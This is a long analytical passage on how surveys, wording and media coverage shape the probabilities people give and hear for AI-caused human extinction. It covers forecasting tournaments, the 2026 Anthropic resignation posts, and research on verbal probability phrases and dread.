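Ignoring arguments can also be dangerous when a decision can't wait. Being wrong about the Bronze Age does little harm, but voters and governments have to do something about AI, even if they only let companies continue. The high stakes make it worth spending more effort on the parts of the argument that a reader can check, and they can justify precautions against a danger that the reader still considers unlikely. But they don't make the argument more likely to be true, and swindlers also often say that there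 is no time to check.

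## How the wording of a question changes the probabilities people give

Many people have no probability of extinction in mind before they take a survey, and their answers depend partly on how the question is asked. In the clearest example, the same people estimated the risk from AI twice in a survey, and their second median estimate was about 600,000 times lower than their first.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

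The Forecasting Research Institute ran this survey alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asking 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, for percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said his first thought was to wonder what the tournament had added, since the institute could have just asked random people on the internet (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

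The institute then asked the same people a different kind of question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
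|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The typical respondent first put the chance of extinction by AI at about 2%, and later at about 1 in 30 million, a hundred times lower than the chance of dying from lightning. With a world population of 8 billion, the first estimate means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A government that based its spending on the first would treat AI as an emergency, while one that used the second would give it low priority.

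AI's share of the total risk changed much less. The median estimate for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half in the second. These ratios are only rough measures of AI's share, but they suggest that people had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers and hardly any view of how large those dangers are.

### Why the answers fell so far

One possible cause is anchoring, where a number or scale that people can already see influences their estimate. Someone who fills in a percentage is likely to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Few people would think of typing 0.0000033%, which is 1 in 30 million as a percentage. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies such as "5 in every 1,000" may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, because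 they avoid decimals. But the percentage scale can't be the whole explanation, because respondents could have answered 0% or 1%, and the median for extinction from any cause was 5%.

The examples could also have acted as an anchor. After reading about a 1 in 10 million chance, people may find it natural to write a number with seven zeros. The institute later asked the question again without the rarest examples, and Karger says several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. This is good evidence that the examples influenced some answers, but it doesn't show how much of the drop they caused.

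Karger suggests that people who chose the lowest number may only have meant that the risk is very low. They may believe that AI could cause extinction but almost certainly won't, and pick an answer that sounds like that in the units offered. A 2% risk sounds small, but the same risk written as 1 in 50 sounds uncomfortably likely because people mostly hear long odds in connection with lotteries, so they choose one in several million instead.

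Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of someone using a percentage this loosely. As he recalls, an interviewer on a *New York Times* podcast asked Khan how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Most superforecasters would consider 15% extremely pessimistic.

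The examples may also have taught people something. In the same interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped her because she could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. It helps less with extinction, since people can't learn anything about AI from how often lightning kills. It could still help people say what they mean, if they had chosen 2% without realizing that it is 6,000 times more likely than dying from lightning.

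The best explanation seems to be that people use numbers loosely, since this accounts for low-sounding answers in both formats. The scale and the examples would then matter because they determine which answers sound low. But the survey can't confirm this, because it changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and everyone answered in percentages first. Some people may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answer was too high.

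The "1 in X" format can also confuse people because a larger number means a smaller risk. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is more likely because 700 is the larger number. Some respondents could therefore have written an enormous X to show that they were very worried. But a great many respondents would have had to make this mistake to produce a median of 1 in 30 million, so it is probably a minor part of the explanation.

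### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would randomly assign new participants to six groups and ask each person only once. Three groups would answer in percentages and three as "1 in X". Within each format, one group would see no examples, one would see examples of everyday events, such as a die landing on five, and one would see examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. The examples would use the same format as the group's answers, so people who answer in percentages would read that the chance of dying from lightning is about 0.0003%.

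If the percentage scale keeps answers high, all three percentage groups should give answers around 2%, even the group that has read about lightning. If the rare examples lower answers, the groups that see them should give tiny probabilities in both formats, and the groups with everyday examples should not. Both could be true, in which case the group with percentages and no rare examples would give the highest probabilities, and the group with odds and rare examples would give the lowest.

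People using numbers loosely could produce any of these results, so the researchers would also need a measure without numbers. After giving a probability, participants could describe the risk in words and say whether they think it is more or less likely than a few familiar events. If two groups' probabilities differed by a factor of thousands but their descriptions and comparisons matched, they would be expressing much the same belief with different numbers. Participants could also estimate risks whose probabilities are known, such as death from a sting or a bicycle accident. Their estimates would show which format makes people more accurate about rare events. Questions about extinction can't show this because the true probability is unknown.

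Repeating this with experts and superforecasters would be particularly useful, since governments and newspapers quote their figures most. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on either group. Both would probably change their answers less than the public did, because many experts had settled on a probability before the tournament began and superforecasters have far more practice with numbers. But even a drop by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the public's, would matter, because it would turn 0.38% into about 1 in 160,000.

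Wording affects experts' estimates too. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a median of 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

### Asking about very small probabilities

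Some people may never have considered extinction by AI until a survey asks about it, which can distort their answers. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give the event too much weight when asked to think about it. Morris calls this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting, because measuring the belief changes it. A 2% answer could therefore come from someone who had never worried about AI before the survey and stopped worrying once it was over. Open questions that ask for no number avoid this, but they measure what people think of unprompted, not how likely they think extinction by AI is.

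Errors with tiny probabilities matter for policy. Morris mentions an argument made by some advocates of the precautionary principle, which says people should guard against serious dangers even without firm evidence. They argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%, which is a thousand times higher. A reader, Stan Pinsent, replied that people probably say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about one-in-100-million events. If Pinsent is right, the forecasts already exaggerate such risks, and raising them further would make the error worse. Pinsent's claim is plausible, but Pinsent offers no data.

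The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities consistently, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probability. It also proposed asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested having people first choose a broad range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They would also see what their answers implied. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and a 0.8% chance of extinction from natural pandemics would learn that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics.

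By September 2024 the institute had begun a large experiment on low and middling probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that the researchers had answers from only a few hundred people and did not yet know whether the result would hold. He expected examples from across the range of probabilities to help, since most of what happens to people on a normal day isn't very rare. A method that proves accurate for events such as lightning deaths, for which last year's figures are a good guide, may not work as well for extinction. Karger suggested also testing intermediate cases, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning in 50 years' time, when technology may have changed the risk.

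People can also misjudge a small probability because they picture a different event from the one in the question. Vasco Grilo, another of Morris's readers, pointed out that the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if 5,000 or fewer people survived, which means losing 99.99994% of the 8 billion people alive. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. He recommended asking about several levels of loss separately. Estimates for extinction would probably then fall, because people would see how much worse it is than the disasters they had in mind.

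Changing the outcome and deadline in a question can almost remove a disagreement. In the institute's project with concerned and sceptical groups, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included losing at least half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group put this probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, though neither group had changed its mind. The sceptics had thought all along that AI could go badly wrong but would take longer to do so, and the question about 2100 did not measure that belief.

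### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people answer "50%" to mean that nobody can tell whether an event will happen, rather than that the event has an even chance. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed this in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999). "Fifty-fifty" can have the same meaning in everyday speech. When a survey asks for a percentage, these people write 50, and the researchers record a precise probability that the respondents never had in mind.

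People who answer 50% because they have no idea can badly distort an average. Suppose 80 out of 100 people think extinction has a 5% chance, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is 14%, almost three times what the people with an opinion believe. The median is still 5%, which is a good reason to prefer it here. But if more than half of the respondents had no idea and wrote 50%, the median would be 50% too, and a newspaper could wrongly report that the typical person thinks humanity has an even chance of extinction.

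*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) may show people falling back on 50% when they know little. Its survey asked AI researchers and members of the public how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The median answer was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public. Each group also guessed the other's median, and the typical guess was 50% in both cases. When members of the public guessed their own group's median, the typical guess was 40%, which was closer to the truth. However, each group may really have thought that the other was more convinced.

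Karger expects forecasters to use 50% in the same way. He thinks someone paid to predict what a random New Yorker would say about a complicated subject might answer 50%, because they would expect the New Yorker to say that. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median before the event fell in the 40% to 60% range, which is also the range someone with no idea would choose. A survey can reduce the problem by offering "don't know" as an answer, or by asking people who write 50% what they meant.

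### Three typical answers from one poll

In June 2023, when warnings about extinction had just become front-page news, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults online for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It adjusted the results to represent the US population. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of Americans would have answered exactly zero.

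As in the survey of AI researchers, high answers pulled the mean well above the median, and Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution. It expected the answers to depend heavily on how it had asked the question, and did not assume that respondents understood what different probabilities imply. The cluster around 1% could be people who had thought about it and settled on 1%, or people who meant "almost certainly not" and chose the lowest whole number above zero.

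The 15% median is more than seven times the 2% that the college graduates gave a year earlier, even though both surveys asked for a percentage and had the same deadline. ChatGPT came out between the two, so opinion may have changed. The samples also differed, since the earlier one was of graduates and the later one represented US adults at every level of education. And the 2023 poll was about a public statement, signed by prominent figures in AI, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which could well have led people to give a higher number. Without knowing how much each of these contributed, nobody can use the two surveys to measure a change in public opinion.

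In April, two months before the June poll, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from a list of phrases instead of giving a number. Asked about the next ten years, 66% said that extinction by AI was "not at all likely", but only 46% said so for the next 50 years. The shorter time frame therefore explains some of the gap between Americans' answers in words and in percentages, though some of it probably remains. Someone who would choose "not at all likely" from a list may still write 1% or 2% in an empty box. The answer format can matter even when the wording stays the same, as AI Impacts found when it compared sliders with buttons.

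### Less worried about accidents, more worried about extinction

The most recent large comparison between the public and specialists comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to represent the US population. These participants may take more care over a forecast than most Americans, and weighting by age or education can't correct for that.

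In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the public gave major harm from AI (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) a much lower probability than the specialists did. In 2022, the public's estimate of extinction by AI had been higher than the superforecasters'.

| Group | Major harm from AI by 2050 (asked in 2026) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (asked in 2022) |
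|---|---|---|
| Public | 35% | 2%, or 1 in 30 million in the other format |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 62% | 3% |

Both specialist groups gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Half of the experts' 62% is 31%, so they thought such an event nearly as likely by 2035 as the public did by 2050.

The public's lower figure may partly reflect what people imagine when they read the question. Forecasters most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or to enable cyberattacks. A failure in a payment system could do $100 billion of damage without hurting anybody, and a lay reader who thinks of killer robots might not count it. In the panel's first three waves, the public's median forecast was also for less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons. Weaker AI would probably cause fewer large accidents, which fits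 the public's lower estimate of harm but not its higher estimate of extinction, since extinction surely requires more powerful AI than a cyberattack does.

Another explanation is that unsure people avoid both ends of the scale. That would make their answers too low for likely events and too high for very unlikely ones, even if they were no more or less worried than other people. The experts' answers make this less convincing. The public rated major harm about 18 times as likely as extinction, the experts about 21 times and the superforecasters 184 times, so the superforecasters are the unusual group by this measure. Either the public and the experts both tend to overstate small probabilities, or the superforecasters underestimated the chance of extinction.

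These ratios are only suggestive, because they combine different people, deadlines and years. Superforecasters now expect much faster AI progress than they did in 2022, and their estimate of extinction may have risen too. The contrast also depends on the format. If the public's answer is 1 in 30 million, then the public was far less worried than superforecasters about extinction as well, and the contrast disappears. Superforecasters answered only in percentages, so the fairest comparison is still the public's 2% with their 0.38%. That comparison supports the claim that the public gives higher numbers when asked for a percentage, but not the claim that ordinary people are more afraid of extinction. To test the second claim, the institute would have to ask the same people both questions in the same year, in more than one format.

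### A question that the professionals misread

In its LEAP survey, the institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel's members would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. When the institute published its first LEAP results in 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, though it had not asked experts for that probability.

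A share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, an expert could be almost certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", perhaps because some members are always enthusiastic about AI.

To work out an expert's probability of rapid progress from the expected share, we need to know how reliable the expert thinks the panel is. Suppose an expert believes that 90% of members will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 10% will choose it if it isn't. An expected share of 23% then implies that the expert gives rapid progress about a 16% chance. If the expert trusts the panel less and puts those figures at 80% and 20%, the same 23% implies a chance of only 5%.

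The institute asked indirectly so that it could score its forecasters by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid.

Asking people to predict other people's answers can also improve accuracy. Karger describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast near-term events. One group had no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being right, and a third predicted what superforecasters would say. The paid group and the group predicting superforecasters' answers were about equally accurate, and both did better than the group with no reward. But asking people to predict others' answers only works if they understand whose answers they are predicting.

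Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording also makes clear that the panel chooses the closest of three descriptions, and even the closest might not be very close. The world could resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two even if AI fell well short of curing cancer.

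Some of the panel's members probably also misread the question. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was. The institute had already excluded a different question, about students' use of AI, because many people had misinterpreted it. Even with the corrected description, the 23% is hard to interpret because nobody knows which question each expert had in mind.

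## How people understand the probabilities that experts announce

Most people hear an expert's probability of extinction in the news, often without the expert's explanation of it. In September 2026 a very large audience heard such a figure this way at once, many of them for the first time.

### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

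Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon in a reply and gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade. He added that existing models posed a low risk, but that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers believed AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

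Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views of Coxon's post, and Constantin soon afterwards reported 150 million. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, gave the audience as more than 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times. These figures don't show how many people saw Hubinger's number, which was in a separate post.

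Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's audience with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. By September many Americans were already angry about data centres, which may have made them more willing to listen. Lichtenberg also mentions the *availability cascade*, a term coined by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's larger audience is not evidence that his warning was better founded than Leike's.

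### An alarm, an admission or an advertisement

Many people heard the 10% figure as a safety warning. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept that risk on a plane. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because people can choose not to fly but can't opt out of human extinction. It also matches Hubinger's caveat, since the danger comes from the next generation of aircraft and not the one about to take off. But an aircraft maker would base such a figure on tests and past flights, whereas inside an AI lab, as Axios points out, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

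The computer scientist Cal Newport took the announced probabilities as an admission. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accused Anthropic's staff of announcing that they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and that they had no interest in stopping. No one declares the latter in the posts he quotes, although Hubinger and Marks were still working at Anthropic. The exact probability hardly matters to this accusation, because a company that knowingly ran even a 2% risk of killing everyone would be almost as blameworthy.

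Others took the warnings as advertising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares to the public, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also treats the warnings as a bid for investment. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, quotes the researcher Parker Thayer, who suspected a campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". The two suspicions conflict, because regulation that destroyed the industry would also destroy the investment. Hall pleaded with investors to avoid the company, so the posts could easily have hurt its business.

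### Two kinds of 10%

Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that a worrying theory about AI is correct. If it is, the expert thinks extinction within a decade is as likely as not, and if it isn't, the expert sees no danger. The overall probability is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, or 10%.

An engineer who has watched 100 out of 1,000 rockets explode might say that the next one has a 10% chance of exploding. An expert might also give a 10% chance that a superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, based on a 20% chance that a theory is right and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. The two risks are equally bad for someone deciding whether to take them once, but they differ when people take them repeatedly. Launching ten rockets gives a 65% chance of at least one explosion. If ten companies each built a superintelligence, and the theory gave each an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe,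 the chance of at least one catastrophe would be just under 20%, because there is an 80% chance that the theory is wrong and all ten are safe.

New evidence can also change the expert's figure much more than the engineer's. One more rocket launch would hardly change the engineer's estimate. But suppose an experiment has a 90% chance of a worrying result if the expert's theory is right, and a 10% chance if it is wrong. A worrying result would raise the expert's confidence in the theory from 20% to 69%, and the probability of extinction from 10% to about 35%. A reassuring result would lower the probability of extinction to about 1.4%. So an expert could reasonably say 10% one month and 35% the next, but a listener who had taken the first figure for a measured failure rate would think somebody had made a bad mistake.

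An average can hide this kind of split. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes control, but warns that such averages mislead when the underlying uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

People have good reason to expect an announced probability to be a measured rate. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people encounter, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. If a financial adviser told a client that a portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted to having guessed, the client would be angry even if the guess had been sincere. The speaker's job strengthens the expectation. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks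 that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead such as Hubinger will assume it is an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's. But unlike an epidemiologist, who can study earlier outbreaks, Hubinger has no earlier extinctions to draw on.

### What gets lost when people repeat a figure

Hubinger's sentence included a time limit and a particular outcome, and his caveat about existing models showed which systems worried him. Other people soon dropped or changed all three.

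**The time limit** was the detail most easily lost. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon. Neither of them said it, and, as with Shendruk's similar slip, the shorter deadline makes the claim more than twice as strong. The summary under the headline reports both men correctly, but many people read only headlines. The headline of Briefly's *Shut It Down* calls Hubinger a former employee and gives no deadline, so readers can't tell from it whether the danger is near or centuries away.

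Axios left out the number and reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. This is accurate, but "non-zero" could also describe a chance of one in a billion.

**The condition** on Hubinger's estimate also disappeared from some retellings. The radio station Gaydio reported that Hubinger was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself. A reader who never sees this condition could conclude that today's chatbots have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Newport instead takes Hubinger to mean agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, so this interpretation replaces the danger Hubinger described with a smaller one.

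**The outcome** being predicted can be unclear even in the expert's original statement. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what Marks could have meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. One listener might include a permanent worldwide dictatorship and another might not. Hubinger's outcome was clear but, as GDN Online noted, he did not explain how it would come about.

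The chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, has a note about these differences but still puts everyone's estimates on one scale from 0% to 100%.

### Words instead of numbers

An expert could avoid false precision by using words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried this for years, assigning each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. "Likely" means 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. On this scale, someone who thinks the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade is slightly above 10% should call it "unlikely". That sounds reassuring, although it describes the same belief that caused the alarm.

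Readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability phrases as the IPCC defines them. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities sentences from climate reports conveyed. The answers were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it meant and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning and to one another. In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota cite the team's finding that people who believe in climate change take the same warming forecast to mean a higher probability than sceptics do. People who already worry about AI may likewise take a phrase such as "a serious chance" to mean a higher probability than others do.

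Juanchich and Sirota studied how people use probability terms when they make forecasts themselves. They showed Americans a chart of projected sea-level rises, most of them near the middle of the range, and asked them to complete a forecast such as "It is unlikely that the sea will rise ... inches." Each group saw the probability in words, as a numerical range, or both. The table shows the share who chose an extreme rise, one that appeared in at most 10% of the projections.

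| Phrase and range | Words only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (10–33%) | 90% | 15% | 62% |
| Possible (33–66%) | 47% | 18% | 3% |
| Virtually certain (99–100%) | 20% | 33% | 47% |

For the terms "unlikely" and "possible", numbers helped people choose a rise whose frequency was closer to the stated probability. The differences in the last row could be due to chance, and an extreme answer there may not be a mistake. If "will rise 10 inches" means a rise of at least 10 inches, that outcome was virtually certain, because every projection showed at least that much.

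Giving people numbers did not remove all the confusion. In the "unlikely" experiment, people who saw only numbers completed a sentence that gave the chance of a rise as between 10% and 33%. They chose rises that appeared in 23% of the projections on average, but then put the chance of those rises at 54%. People who saw both words and numbers chose rises that appeared in 14% of the projections and put their chance at 29%, which is still a large gap.

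"Possible" is an especially risky word to use in warnings about AI. Juanchich and Sirota report that people take it to mean a probability of about 35–60% on average, but in earlier experiments people used it for outcomes that occurred 10% of the time. A researcher who replaced "10%" with "possible" to sound less alarming could therefore make listeners think the probability is higher. Those experiments were about batteries and sea levels, and participants could see how often each outcome occurred, so the effect may be different for extinction.

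Experts may also worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words rather than a numerical range. This is encouraging for experts who would rather say "between 1% and 30%" than "10%". But the figures in the experiments came from measurements, and saying that a count may be slightly off is a much smaller admission than saying that nobody knows how to calculate a probability. Harford reports that Hinton made the larger admission in the BBC interview in which he defended Hubinger's figure, saying that "nobody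 really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Dread

Even someone who understands a probability may ignore it when frightened. In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this *probability neglect*. When a possible outcome stirs strong emotions, people respond to how bad it is and give little weight to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee on what people would pay to avoid various risks. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, so the much higher probability made little difference.

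In research that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized in 1987, people rated hazards on many qualities, which tended to fall into two groups. One group, which he called *dread*, included how uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary a hazard was. The other included how new and poorly understood it was. People saw more risk in dreaded hazards and wanted stricter regulation of them. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic thought that the public cared about things that a count of yearly deaths leaves out, such as whether those at risk had any choice.

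Extinction by AI has nearly all these qualities, so many people would probably react to a 1% chance much as they would to a 10% chance. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning with different percentages. But similar reactions would not prove that people were irrational, because even a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, and a sensible person could demand urgent action at either figure.

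Dread can also make people avoid thinking about a risk. Gowers admits he has resisted thinking about extinction by AI, partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that would follow. Someone who came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years would have to justify not working to reduce it. Some unworried people may therefore have avoided the question rather than considered the argument and rejected it.

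### Whether experts should publish such numbers

Gold wants AI company employees to keep warning people but to stop giving probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not base policy on these probabilities, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing them. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and they argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction by AI in any of the usual ways.

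One way to estimate the risk from AI is to count similar cases, but there are none. Another is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones and understand the physics of the damage. The risk from AI depends on future technology and politics, and no such theory exists for those. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it was invisible on the organizers' graph.

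They think a good track record can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart reliably would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

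That result depends on the mix of questions. If every question were about a one-in-a-million event, the second forecaster would say 1% every time. If those forecasts were right, about five of the events would happen in 500 questions, but almost certainly none would. So researchers could detect the exaggeration if they asked about enough rare events. But a forecaster who was accurate about those events might still be inaccurate about AI, which is the more serious part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

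In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but they object to using a number that nobody can justify to make burdensome decisions for everyone.

Defenders of the numbers reply that governments have to make these decisions anyway and will rely on vaguer words if they don't have numbers. Two advisers could both call the risk "serious" and discover only after a law has passed that one meant 0.1% and the other 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor use such words themselves when they recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Both statements depend on judgements of probability, but a reader can't tell how large they think either risk is.

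One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also work well if the risk is high, since nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't establish how dangerous AI is, and a government that waits for proof still accepts the risk, however large it turns out to be.

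Another reader pointed out that a single p(doom) doesn't show how much an action would change the risk, which a government needs to know. Better forecasting would not solve this problem. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason.

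Some forecasts are easier to check. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Those two figures are hard to test, but people will be able to see whether the smaller disasters happen as often as predicted, which may be some guide to the larger ones. Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be enough. He recalls a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or laptops.

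Experts who want to warn the public have several alternatives to a bare percentage, and Valentine describes the drawbacks of each. "A small but serious chance" is easy to say but leaves out the estimate. The median from a survey of researchers is factual, but it isn't the speaker's own view. Calling the risk far too high without giving a number conveys very little. The best option is probably to give the number and explain that no good model exists and that researchers disagree about the basic assumptions. The expert with the worrying theory could also give both parts of the estimate, a 20% chance that the theory is right and an even chance of extinction if it is. This would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's request that forecasters explain how they reached their figures. But Valentine warns that such explanations are rarely quoted intact. Hubinger's estimate was only ten words long, yet within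 two days a headline had misstated its deadline.

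## What happens to people's views when they are given the arguments

Six studies gave people some of the reasons behind experts' estimates of the risk, or at least a warning about it, and recorded their views afterwards. Most of the researchers wanted the public to take the danger more seriously, so it matters how each study counted a change of mind.

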